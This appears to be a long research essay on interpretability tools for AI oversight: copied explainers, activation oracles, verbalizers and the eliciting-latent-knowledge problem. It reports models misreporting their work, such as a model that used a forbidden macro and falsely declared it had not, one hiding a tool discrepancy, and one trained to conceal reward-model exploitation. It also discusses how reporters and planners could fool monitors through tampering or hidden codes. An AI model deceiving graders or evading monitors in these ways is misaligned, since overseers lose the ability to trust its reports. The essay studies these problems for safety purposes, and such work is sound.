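L(*ω*) = −E[ log p_*ω*( *T*(*M*, *q*) | *q* ) ]

The loss falls as the explainer gives the procedure's answer a higher probability. Training changes only *ω*, so the target stays fixed even when the explainer began as a copy of it.

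The main feature experiment used Llama-3.1-8B as the target and five models as explainers. A language model graded the descriptions of individual features against the published labels. Full activations have no labels, so their score is the correlation between where a description implies the vector is active and where it is actually active. The maximum for both scores is 100.

| Explainer | Similarity of activations to the target's | Individual features | Full activations |
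|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the copy) | identical at the start | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.6% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.3% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with a pre-trained connection | 21.5% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |

Explainers are broadly more accurate the more similar they are to the model they explain, and a larger explainer does not make up for being less similar. The accuracy gap is small on features like those in training and large on full activations, which no explainer had trained on. On full activations, Qwen scored lower than a simple program that found the most similar training feature and repeated its description. That program scored 38.9.

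But the copy did not beat Llama-3-8B, which has the same architecture and very similar training. When the target was Gemma-2-9B, its instruction-tuned version scored 57.1, well above the copy's 43.5, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5. The access in these experiments seems to be shared by similar networks rather than unique to one model.

Some of the outsiders' disadvantage may also come from how they were connected to the target. Two networks can both represent cities but along different directions, so an outsider needs a learned map from the target's vectors to its own. Llama-3.1-70B scored only 12.6 on full activations when its map started out random, and 33.8 when the map was first trained to line up the two models' activations. Qwen's map had no such advance training. If a better map closed the remaining gap, the copy's advantage on features would come from sharing the target's vector format.

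For the other two kinds of question, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama-3.1-8B model to explain themselves and each other. The table gives the share of predictions that were exactly right.

| Target and task | Copy of the target | Other model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, activation patching | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Llama, activation patching | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Qwen, input ablation | 83.4% | 58.1% |
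| Llama, input ablation | 63.8% | 56.7% |

The copy did better in both directions, so the result does not come from one model being the better explainer. Without training, Qwen scored 5.0% on patching and 8.9% on ablation. It predicted that removing a hint would change its answer only 8.6% of the time, but the answer changed in about half of the cases. A model apparently needs training to use whatever access it has to its own states.

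Much of this advantage may come from processing the same text in nearly the same way as the target, as in self-simulation, and less from reading a recorded state. Without the patched-in activation, Qwen's accuracy in explaining itself fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, which is still better than Llama did with the activation. In the hint task, the explainer never receives an activation.

Copies also learned from fewer examples. With 0.8% of the training features, the copy of Llama reached 71% of its final grade on individual features, while Qwen reached 35% of its final grade, which was lower than the copy's. This could matter a good deal in practice because reference explanations are expensive to produce.

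### A copy that explains the frozen original

These experiments suggest a third design, besides the explanation head and the unrelated translator. Developers copy a trained agent, freeze the original and keep using it to choose actions, and train only the copy to explain. Li, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense, but they chose it because they considered explaining existing models more useful.

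The copied explainer starts with the original's weights, so it keeps whatever access those weights provide. Using a copy also means that the explainer and the agent no longer share a reward. In the forbidden-route example, a flattering account from the copy would not increase the driving robot's reward, and training the copy could not change the robot's route. Like any separate translator, the copy can still learn to please raters if their ratings determine its score.

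Training also changes how the copy itself behaves, so it could end up explaining the wrong model. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B on a fixed set of explanations of its original behaviour. They added a penalty for departing from that behaviour:

L = L_explanation + λ · KL( original's answers ‖ trained model's answers )

The trained model still drifted a little from the original despite the penalty. When the correct explanations for the two models differed as a result, the trained model usually described its own new behaviour (79% of the time for hints in multiple-choice questions, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals). Without the penalty, it drifted further and explained the original's behaviour better than its own.

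This helps a self-explaining agent, because its explanations can follow changes in its behaviour without new labels, but it is a fault in a copied explainer, because the overseer needs to know about the original. Developers can look for this fault by testing the copy on cases where it and the original behave differently. The original is frozen, so its behaviour is always available as the correct answer.

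When Guo and colleagues swapped activations between prompts, the changes that shifted the model's answer also shifted its explanation, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This is some evidence that the coupling arises because the explanation reuses the computation that produces the behaviour. This reuse makes a copy useful as an explainer, but it may also be why the copy ends up describing itself.

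### Descriptions that only repeat the input

Other translators, like activation oracles, may succeed only by recovering the text their target was reading. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on LatentQA decoders and on Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation into a model's prompt without further training. On factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, a Llama decoder with access to activations averaged 64%, and so did the same language model given only the original text and the question. Ministral, another open model, averaged 61% with activations and 68% with the text alone. Tests like these cannot show that a translator has read its target's stored knowledge.

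The researchers then invented people and fine-tuned the target on their biographies, so that it learned facts the decoder had not. When a person's name suggested the right country, the decoder gave that country 72% of the time. This fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the facts among the names, and when both the names and the facts were made up, the decoder got nothing right. In the reverse test, the decoder had learned the invented facts and the target had not. The decoder still produced those facts 12 to 45% of the time, depending on the question, although a faithful translator should have scored zero.

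These findings are strong grounds for distrusting a translator with more knowledge than its target, but weaker evidence that activations hold nothing beyond the input. In a related test, even a linear probe trained on the activations recovered the invented facts only 18 to 38% of the time, so the facts may have been hard to find in the recorded activations. Bazzani and Mossing's model identified authors better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text, which repetition of the input does not explain.

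Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues propose a control that could overturn their conclusion. Researchers would pick inputs to which the target and the translator give different answers, then check whether giving the translator the target's activations moves its answer towards the target's. A copied explainer especially needs this test because it begins with all of the target's knowledge, so it may state a fact correctly from its own knowledge instead of reading it from the target's activations.

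### How strict a test should be

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, count a self-report as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same or less computation. They asked four models to write a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence and then report whether their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks words, was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one. Their answers were no more accurate than chance, and no more accurate than when one model judged another's sentence.

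Temperature is an awkward choice because it acts on the word probabilities after the network has calculated them. The result would not hold in general if models were better at reporting something the network does compute than outside models using the same amount of compute. Taking compute into account is still useful for the warehouse. If a linear probe detects wet floors as well as a copied explainer does, the copy's access doesn't justify the extra compute for that question.

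*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input words predicted the labels as well as the models did, and the models' accuracy fell almost to chance when the labels no longer depended on the text's meaning. The models may therefore have inferred the labels from the text rather than by accessing their activations. Success on labels that no input-only classifier could predict would answer this objection, but it would not show that a model monitors itself. A model can use its activations without representing anything about them, as it does when it judges the sentiment of a review.

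Other results from 2026 are split. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that models' own explanations predict their behaviour better than explanations from other model families, even stronger ones. The claim of self-knowledge would be weaker if a closely related model's explanations did equally well. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own and each other's answers, and found no advantage for self-training. Li, Guo and colleagues found a 25-point advantage on hints with very similar models, so the kind of question probably matters. The finding of no advantage would need revising if the self-trained models did better with fewer examples or on questions about internal states.

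### When the copy cannot write

All of these explainers are language models. Developers would have to attach one to a copy of the warehouse robot, and nobody appears to have tested whether a copy keeps its advantage with a language model attached.

The part of the advantage from shared coordinates could easily be lost, because the attached language model would read the latent states through an adapter, just as an outside model would. Self-simulation might carry over better, because the copy contains the robot's actor and so could predict what the robot would do if the floor were dry, then pass the result to the language model. Developers could get the same prediction by running the frozen robot in a simulator, but a copy might need fewer labelled replays and could help with scenes the simulator reproduces badly.

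A fair test would train three explainers on the same replays, with the same language model and equally well-trained adapters. One would be built on a copy of the robot, one on a robot trained from different random weights, and one on an ordinary vision network. All three would receive the camera feed and the original robot's latent states. The developers would then repeat the test without the latent states to measure how well the explainers do from the camera feed alone. If the explainer built on the copy beat the one built on the other robot, that would be evidence that access depends on the robot's own weights. If those two tied but beat the one built on the vision network, a robot trained from different weights would work as well as a copy. If all three tied, an unrelated translator would work as well.

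## Does a separate translator escape the problem of eliciting latent knowledge?

A translator with full access to a latent state may still not report what it contains. It might use the state only to recover the camera image, then write what a person looking at that image would conclude. This is an instance of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training a model to report what it knows when the trainer cannot check the answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center.

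### The SmartVault

One example of the problem is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that guard a diamond. The owners can watch the diamond on camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so they train an AI system to operate them. A predictor takes the camera's view and a possible sequence of actions, and generates the video it expects the camera to record next. People judge some of these videos, and another model learns to predict their judgements. A planner then searches for the actions whose video gets the best predicted judgement. The warehouse robot does much the same when it imagines two routes and compares them.

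This search cannot distinguish a safe diamond from a video of a safe diamond. A plan too complicated for people to follow might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, because otherwise it could not predict the footage from a camera that no longer shows the room. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, but they look for signs of it, such as a feature of the computation that reliably tracks a fact and helps the predictor make its predictions. They would rather not rely on extra cameras, because the owners would then be adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

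Christiano and colleagues propose a reporter, a second head that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" A reporter attached this way is an explanation head, but the formal statement of the problem allows two kinds of training. Developers can train the predictions and answers together under a modified loss, or they can finish training the predictor and then fine-tune it to answer questions. In the accompanying pseudocode, the reporter has its own weights and takes a question and the predictor's latent state as input, as a separate translator would. The problem therefore covers both explanation heads and separate translators. Christiano and colleagues say it also carries over almost word for word to agents trained by reinforcement learning without a predictor.

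### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious way to train a reporter is to start with cases people can understand. Developers let a weak AI operate the vault and train the reporter on people's answers about what is happening. They then hope the reporter will also answer honestly when a stronger AI does things people cannot follow.

To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor and the people each use a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's variables might record what is at each point in the building, while people think about where the diamond is. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the people's by finding the point that contains the diamond and checking whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, then works out what a person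 would conclude from them.

Suppose the developers label 1,000 training scenes. If every label is correct, both reporters get a perfect score, so the data favour neither. Now suppose that ten of the scenes contain a fake diamond that fools the labellers, so they label all ten "safe". The direct translator says "stolen" for those scenes, which is true but does not match the labels.

| Scenes | Direct translator's errors | Human simulator's errors |
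|---|---|---|
| 1,000 training scenes, all labels correct | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 training scenes, 10 fakes labelled "safe" | 10 | 0 |
| 100 later thefts that people cannot detect, scored against the truth | 0 | 100 |

If each reporter assigns 99% probability to its own answer, the average training loss in the second row is 0.056 for the direct translator and 0.010 for the human simulator. Training then favours the human simulator, which will miss every later theft. This happens only when labellers make systematic mistakes, which a reporter can predict from the scene. If labellers sometimes press the wrong key at random, neither reporter can predict when, and the errors raise both losses equally.

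Christiano and colleagues think labelling mistakes are probably the easier part of the problem. Developers could penalise the reporter only for answers that a person confidently rejects, and train an AI critic to point out how the labellers might be wrong. If the critic persuades the labellers to leave the ten fakes unlabelled, the two reporters again score equally, and training will still produce whichever is easier to learn.

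Labels from better-informed people don't guarantee that training produces a direct translator either. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws, and a person operating the vault secretly exploits number 9. An onlooker who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will miss it. If the operator supplies the label, the direct translator will match it better than a reporter that simulates the onlooker. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred flaws, also gets the label right. That reporter still fails when the AI exploits some physical effect that nobody understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but training a predictor might be a much more efficient way to acquire such knowledge than explaining it to people. People could also adopt the best predictive model that training can find, but that model might have no variable that corresponds to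 "diamond".

### Penalties that might favour the direct translator

Since the data may not separate the two reporters, Christiano and colleagues consider adding a penalty to the loss:

L = L_answers + λ · penalty

When both reporters answer the training questions equally well, training selects the one with the smaller penalty. The researchers want a method that works however the predictor reasons, so they reject a penalty once they find one plausible case in which training would select the human simulator.

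A penalty on complexity can stop favoring the direct translator over the human simulator as the predictor grows. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the direct translator needs only a dictionary. But the dictionary can grow with the predictor, and the model of people stays the same size. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. They imagine people in that world who see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block and who think in terms of objects that move or flicker. The predictor tracks every cell, so the direct translator must store the exact cell pattern of each object. As these patterns get larger, the rules people use to describe the objects take up less and less space by comparison, until the human simulator is simpler than the direct translator.

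Developers could instead penalise computation time. The human simulator has to run through the whole human model to answer even one question, whereas the direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. But the direct translator could still be slower. If the predictor has ten trillion variables, looking up an answer may involve reading a great many of them, while the human reasoning needed for the training questions may be easy. This counterexample is weaker because the researchers cannot rule out a set of training questions hard enough to make the direct translator faster, which they leave open for further work.

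Another option is to penalise a reporter for relying on late variables in the predictor's computation, because the human simulator needs the video, which the predictor computes last. Suppose a thief hides the empty pedestal behind a fake screen that later tears. The direct translator can answer "stolen" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the screen tears. A more careful thief defeats this penalty. He first rigs the camera to show the diamond indefinitely, and will steal it only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain whether he will take it. A reporter that answers "safe" at this point relies on fewer late variables than an honest one.

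The direct translator works with only one predictor, and it would produce gibberish if someone rearranged that predictor's variables. The human simulator would keep working as long as it could find the video. Developers could therefore penalise reporters that work with many different predictors. But a human simulator can avoid this penalty by checking a detail of the predictor before answering and giving nonsense answers if the detail is not as expected, so that it too works with only one predictor. The check is easy if the predictor is simple to describe, as the rules of the Game of Life are.

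The last penalty is for implausible patterns in answers across many situations. Suppose that reading one memory address over and over helps to corrupt the camera, but people do not know this. When the system does it, the predictor puts the chance of tampering at 49% and the chance of a successful defence at 1%, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People who see a safe-looking diamond consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely, and either one is enough to explain what they see. The human simulator therefore reports each about 25% of the time, and hardly ever both together. This strange negative correlation distinguishes it from the direct translator, which reports 49% and 1%, with no link between the two.

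A more elaborate human simulator could adjust its answers to cancel the correlations that people check for. To know which way to adjust them, it would need a better model of the world than people have, though perhaps only twice as large. That model would still be tiny compared with a predictor a trillion times the size of the human model. Christiano and colleagues admit that this argument has gaps, and they think some consistency check may still give the direct translator a large advantage.

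The counterexamples show that each penalty could fail, not that training would usually produce a human simulator. Such a failure matters more if the overseer has no independent way to notice it. For practical use, the researchers suggest training many reporters with different data and penalties, and treating a plan as suspect if any of them reports tampering. This helps only if developers have not trained some reporters to raise alarms just to make the set more varied.

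### What changes when the translator is separate

A separate translator trained on human labels still faces the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose the warehouse robot passes a spill in aisle 4, and ten seconds later glare hides the spill from the camera. The robot's memory, *h*, may still record the spill, but a narrator who watches only the later footage writes "the aisle is clear". A translator that reads the memory and mentions the spill then scores worse than one that describes only what the footage shows. Freezing the robot's weights does not correct the label. DreamerV3's training also makes its latent states useful for reconstructing the camera image, so a human simulator can easily recover the image it needs to predict the narrator's label.

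Separate weights remove one shortcut to learning the human simulator. A predictor that has to forecast what people will do probably contains a model of how people think. Christiano and colleagues consider it almost inevitable that a jointly trained reporter would reuse this model, which could make the human simulator easier to learn. An explanation head on the warehouse robot could likewise reuse what the robot has learned about workers. A separate translator cannot share those weights, but one built from a language model already has a much better model of what people say and believe. Christiano and colleagues also doubt that blocking the shortcut would solve the problem, since a reporter can learn to simulate people without help from the predictor.

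As with a copied explainer, the translator's score cannot change the frozen robot's behaviour or reward. This protects the behaviour from approval pressure. Even without that pressure, the translator can become a human simulator if its training labels describe what people believe.

Labels taken from a simulator's own records do not have this fault, since the label is "wet" even when glare hides the water. But *ELK prize results* (2022), the Alignment Research Center's report on a contest for solutions to the problem, objects that simulations realistic enough to train a competitive predictor may be very hard to build. It adds that if the predictor also learns from the real world, a reporter that is honest in simulation may not stay honest outside it. The warehouse developers could test for this by spilling real water. They would have no such test for facts that nobody can check in the real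 building, and those facts are why the problem exists.

### Which reporter does training find?

The counterexamples do not show what happens with real networks. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Belrose and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and to answer correctly otherwise. They then trained linear probes on the models' activations to test whether the probes could recover the right answer when the model gave the wrong one.

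The probes usually could, especially in the middle layers. The best method closed 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful prompts on a standard measure of how well a classifier ranks true statements above false ones, and 75% when the questions were harder than those used to train the probe. The second result is encouraging because the SmartVault example casts doubt on whether training on easy cases will work for hard ones.

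The test is easier than the SmartVault in some respects, though. The models answered the same kinds of question correctly without "Bob" in the prompt, so the truth was evidently available in a form close to their ordinary output. The errors were also planted. Finally, a linear probe has little capacity to simulate a person. A translator built from a large language model has far more, which makes its reports more useful but also makes the human simulator easier to learn.

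*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger and colleagues, 2023) is closer to the vault example. Each example in its datasets describes a situation in text, along with several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. The measurements can all be positive either because the outcome occurred or because of tampering. The task is to tell these cases apart, given a model that predicts the measurements well. The paper's techniques beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets but fell short of the best achievable performance. The measurements correspond to the vault's cameras, so this partial success suggests that the information is sometimes recoverable, but not reliably enough to protect anything valuable.

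The ELK report compares a reporter that gives the predictor's knowledge with one that gives what people believe. A translator that is itself a language model can also answer from its own knowledge. In more recent experiments by Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, decoders did this with invented facts that the target had never seen. An overseer might mistake such an answer for success, because it could be true even though the target does not know it.

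### Training without labels

If labels are the problem, researchers could try to avoid using them. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by the research group EleutherAI, describes a project that builds on contrast-consistent search, a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that looks for knowledge in a language model's activations. EleutherAI considers it risky simply to ask a model what it thinks, partly because training a model to predict human text rewards likely statements rather than true ones.

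Contrast-consistent search turns each question into two statements, one that answers yes and one that answers no. It records the model's activations for both, *x*⁺ and *x*⁻, and trains a probe *p* to give each a probability of being true. No labels are involved. The loss has one term for consistency and one for confidence:

L = [ *p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻)) ]² + min( *p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻) )²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. A probe that tracks the truth assigns 1 to the true statement and 0 to the false one, so its loss is zero.

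A probe can also reach a loss of zero by tracking almost any other yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether a person watching the camera would answer yes. It only has to output 1 and 0 when the property holds, and 0 and 1 when it does not. *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar et al., 2023) proves a general result of this kind. Its experiments found that unsupervised methods picked up whichever feature was most prominent in the activations, which could be the opinion of a character mentioned in the prompt. In the SmartVault case, the human simulator therefore passes the consistency test as easily as the direct translator does.

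Natural language autoencoders also avoid labels on the latent state, because their loss compares the original activation with one rebuilt from the text. This constrains the description more than consistency does. If a rigged camera and an untampered one lead to different activations, describing them identically makes the reconstruction less accurate. But the loss doesn't require the description to express the difference truthfully. If someone swapped the words "safe" and "stolen" everywhere in the verbalizer's output and in how the reconstructor reads it, the rebuilt activations, and therefore the loss, would stay the same.

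The translator's words get their usual meanings mainly from the warm start, whose summaries describe what a well-informed reader of the text would notice. Reconstruction training can add information that no reader could have had, but a false detail would reduce the loss as much as a true one if the translator used it consistently.

One popular group of the 197 proposals in the 2022 contest had a similar objective. These proposals rewarded the reporter when another AI could use its answers, most often to guess the predictor's activations. The Alignment Research Center found two ways for such a reporter to succeed without being honest. It could hide information in its phrasing, which developers can partly prevent by stripping out everything except the meaning. It could also hide information in its choice of claims about things that people cannot check. Ten yes-or-no claims of this kind can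 distinguish 1,024 states, even if all of them are false. The Center thought this second method might not always be feasible, and it gave prizes to proposals that only this method could defeat.

The checks that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran for hidden codes, such as paraphrasing, mainly address the first method, because they leave the claims intact, including the false ones. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing false claims related to the text hurt reconstruction more than removing unrelated false claims, so some false claims carry information. These claims need not be a code, because a nearly right detail also helps the reconstructor. Either way, an overseer who reads such a claim literally forms a false belief, and the loss has no term that would correct it.

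### Honest reports about a dishonest model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbalizer may report honestly even when its target model would not. They compare autoencoders with the simpler option of asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether a conversation was part of an evaluation. A deceptive model could lie in reply. The verbalizer is rewarded for how well its description captures the activation, so its training gives it no incentive to protect the target. It also receives only one activation rather than the whole conversation, and they speculate that this leaves it less material for drawing its own conclusions.

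The first half of this argument seems right, since a verbalizer trained only on reconstruction has no incentive to make the target look good. But the swapped words show that reconstruction alone doesn't give it a reason to tell the truth either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a verbalizer could draw inferences beyond what the activation contains. They also raise the possibility that some information cannot be put into words. For instance, a model with a planted backdoor may be unable to describe its trigger even when other methods can detect it.

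Their own audits partly test the claim. In one, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool, and they referred to deception when it gave the answer. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported the account of the arithmetic. The references to deception are harder to confirm, and the researchers interpret them as the model registering the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive.

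In another case, from the safety checks on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a programming task without macros. It used one and added a line to its script declaring that it had not. The autoencoder's description was that the model was thinking about how a grader would see its work and regarded the line as a way to mislead that grader. Anyone who read the script could have caught the false statement, but the autoencoder's description adds a motive, which nobody can check directly.

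A version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to conceal its exploitation of reward models provides a stronger test, because they knew what it was hiding. The model had learned about flaws in reward models from invented documents describing a fictional University of Oxford study. The verbalizer started as a copy of this model, so it might have inherited the tendency to conceal them. But its descriptions mentioned the flaws more often as training went on, apart from an unexplained spike halfway through. Some named the Oxford study, which did not appear in the autoencoder's training data. The concealment training evidently did not stop the verbalizer from revealing what the model had been trained to hide.

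It is less clear whether the verbalizer read the secret from the activations. It was a copy of the target, so it had learned from the same invented documents, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that its starting weights contain implicit knowledge of them. Reconstruction training may simply have made it less reluctant to reveal what it already knew. This possibility doesn't matter to an auditor who wants to discover the secret, but it is crucial to the claim that a verbalizer honestly reports its target's state.

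Swapping the models would distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers could give this verbalizer activations from an ordinary Claude Haiku 3.5, which was not trained on the documents. If its output still mentioned the Oxford study, that information would come from the verbalizer's own weights. They could also train a verbalizer from the ordinary model and give it the secretive model's activations. If its output described the flaws as known biases of reward models, that information would have to come from the activations. This second test looks feasible, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that autoencoders seem to transfer well between differently fine-tuned versions of a model, although they did not study this carefully.

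In all three cases, the overseer could establish the main facts another way, from the rigged tool, the script or the invented documents. An equivalent test for the SmartVault would need an agent that plans in a simulator and can tamper with a camera there. Researchers would train the verbalizer first on captions of the camera images and then on reconstruction. They would then give it pairs of latent states that have identical camera images, where only one state involves tampering. A human simulator would describe both states identically. Different descriptions would show that the verbalizer had detected a difference, but only a description that mentioned the tampering would be useful to the overseer.

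## Does a translator stay independent once its reports are used?

Training a translator on a frozen agent cannot change that agent, but developers can change it in response to the translator's reports. The warehouse developers might subtract reward whenever the translator reports a forbidden route. They might instead reject any plan or version of the robot that gets a bad report, or use the reports to work out what went wrong and change the training data. Each use lets the reports influence which agent ends up in the warehouse, so a clean report on that agent is weaker evidence than if nobody had acted on the reports.

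### A planner that finds the reporter's mistakes

The SmartVault's planner shows that this can happen without further training. Its owners could ask the reporter about every plan and reject those for which it reports that the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues note that the owners wouldn't need to understand how the tampering worked, only that something was wrong. This protects the diamond if the reporter is a direct translator, but if it is a human simulator, the search goes back to favouring any tampering that would fool a person.

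A reporter that is almost always right can fail in the same way. Suppose, as an illustration, that one plan in 1,000 produces a perfect-looking video and also gets a false "safe" from the reporter. Suppose too that these plans score higher than honest ones, because faking the video is easier than stopping a skilled thief. The chance that a search through *N* plans comes across at least one of them is

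1 − 0.999^*N*

If the reporter misjudges 0.1% of ordinary plans, the chance that a search includes at least one misjudged plan is 1% for 10 plans, 63% for 1,000 and nearly 100% for 10,000. Assuming misjudged plans score well, the planner picks one whenever it finds one, so a longer search makes the reporter less reliable on the chosen plan, even though its error rate on ordinary plans doesn't change. If misjudged plans scored no better than others, the chosen plan would be misjudged in only one in 1,000 searches, regardless of search length.

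### Filtering a hundred policies

In another example with invented numbers, the developers train 100 candidate policies for the warehouse robot, of which 60 are sound and 40 have a flaw, such as cutting through the pedestrian zone. The translator reports 30 of the flawed policies, misses the other 10 and raises no false alarms. The developers reject the 30. Of the 70 that remain, 10 are flawed, so the flawed share falls from 40% to about 14%.

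This is a large improvement, but the translator misses every remaining flaw. If developers ran it again on the 70 policies and took finding no flaws as proof of soundness, they would be wrong about one policy in seven.

The filter doesn't create new flaws. If the developers train another 100 policies in the same way, they should again expect about 10 unreported flaws. Repeated training on the reports can produce more unreported flaws. Suppose the developers keep all 100 policies and penalise the 30 flawed ones until the translator stops reporting them, and that 20 lose the flaw while 10 keep it in a form that the translator misses.

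| | Sound | Flawed and reported | Flawed and unreported | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 60 | 30 | 10 | 40% |
| After filtering | 60 | 0 | 10 | 14% |
| After training on the reports | 80 | 0 | 20 | 20% |

Training has halved the number of flawed policies but doubled the number whose flaws go unreported. It would leave a smaller share of flawed policies than the filter only if at most 4 of the 30 flaws remained and went unreported. The developers cannot tell from the translator's reports whether training met that limit, because the reports look the same either way.

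Filtering can be hard to distinguish from training. If the developers reject a version, adjust the training and repeat until a version passes, they are slowly training on the reports by hand. This puts much less pressure on the policy than a reward would, because each verdict on a finished policy gives the developers at most one bit of information, whereas a reward can provide feedback on every trip.

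Reports can do more good when people use them to find a cause. For example, the autoencoder descriptions that kept mentioning Russian led Anthropic's researchers to faulty training examples. Fixing such data can also remove unreported flaws. If one batch of bad data had caused all 30 reported flaws and 6 of the 10 unreported ones, fixing it would leave 4 flawed policies out of 100.

### A decoder that also steers

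Training on a translator's reports needs no extra machinery if the translator is a neural network. Pan and colleagues used their LatentQA decoder to change a language model as well as to read its activations. A developer writes a question and the answer they want, for instance "What is the assistant's tone?" and "Formal". The decoder reads the target model's activations as usual, and the loss measures how unlikely it finds the wanted answer:

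L(*θ*) = −log p_decoder( wanted answer | activations of the target, question )

Here *θ* stands for the target's weights, and the decoder's weights stay fixed. The loss is 1.61 if the decoder gives "Formal" a probability of 0.2, and 0.11 if it gives 0.9. Training backpropagates this loss through the decoder to the activations, and then to the target's weights. Pan and colleagues used this method to reduce a model's preference for stereotyped sentences and to control the sentiment of its text. The training therefore changed what the model wrote as well as what the decoder reported.

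For the warehouse robot, the question could be "Is the robot about to enter the pedestrian zone?" and the desired answer "no". Training could lower the loss equally by changing the robot's plan or by changing only how the latent state represents the plan, so that the decoder answers "no" even though the robot still drives through the zone. After this training, the decoder's "no" is poor evidence about the route, because the developers have optimised the robot to produce it. Pan and colleagues also acknowledge that their decoder can hallucinate, in which case training would correct a fault that the target never had.

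A gradient through the decoder shapes the latent state more directly than a reward does. In DreamerV3, the reward can shape the latent states only through the networks that predict reward and value. If developers subtracted reward for unfavourable reports, much of the effect would be on the actor, which would learn to reach situations that the translator describes favourably, including any that it misdescribes. The planner has the same problem, but the actor would learn this behaviour and retain it.

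### Reading later versions of the agent

Accuracy can also fall when the agent changes for reasons unrelated to the translator's reports. Suppose the translator detects water by reading one direction in a robot's latent state. Wet floors score 1.0, dry floors score 0, and the translator reports water when the score is above 0.6. The developers then retrain the robot for a new warehouse, which rotates the direction that represents wetness by 60 degrees. A wet floor now scores cos 60° = 0.5 on the old direction, so the translator no longer reports water, even though the robot still drives around it.

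The best evidence on how well translators cope with such changes comes from activation oracles. Karvonen and colleagues did not refit their oracles to the fine-tuned models they tested, so the oracles' partial success at finding secrets shows that some of their skill transfers. In another test, they fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people. They gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's name, then asked about details such as favourite food. On the open models, oracles answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for the same models without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

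It is hard to tell how much of the shortfall comes from drift. The fine-tuned open models answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people correctly but scored close to chance on yes-or-no versions, so the facts may not have been clearly present in the activations. Comparing each oracle with one refitted to the fine-tuned copy would help separate this explanation from drift. Karvonen and colleagues' narrow fine-tuning also made only small changes to the models, and they point out that realistic training alters a model in many more ways. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists generalisation of the learned mapping from activations to text as an open challenge for LatentQA.

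An oracle gives little warning when it has gone out of date. Its training doesn't teach it to express uncertainty, and Karvonen and colleagues found that it often answers even when its confidence is low. An autoencoder is easier to check because developers can recalculate its reconstruction error on each new version without labels. A sharp rise would show that the translator no longer fits. But an important loss could cause only a small rise, since one fact about the floor may account for very little of the latent state's variance.

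Refitting takes a moderate amount of compute. Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle for a 70-billion-parameter model in 90 GPU-hours, and one for Qwen3-8B in 10 GPU-hours on an older type of GPU. The reinforcement stage alone took about 576 GPU-hours for the Gemma-3-27B autoencoder. The warehouse robot's developers could reuse many of their labels by replaying the same simulated scenes through the new version, since a label such as "the floor is wet" describes the scene. They would still have to check the refitted translator, because fine-tuning an oracle on a changed model's activations has sometimes given the oracle blind spots.

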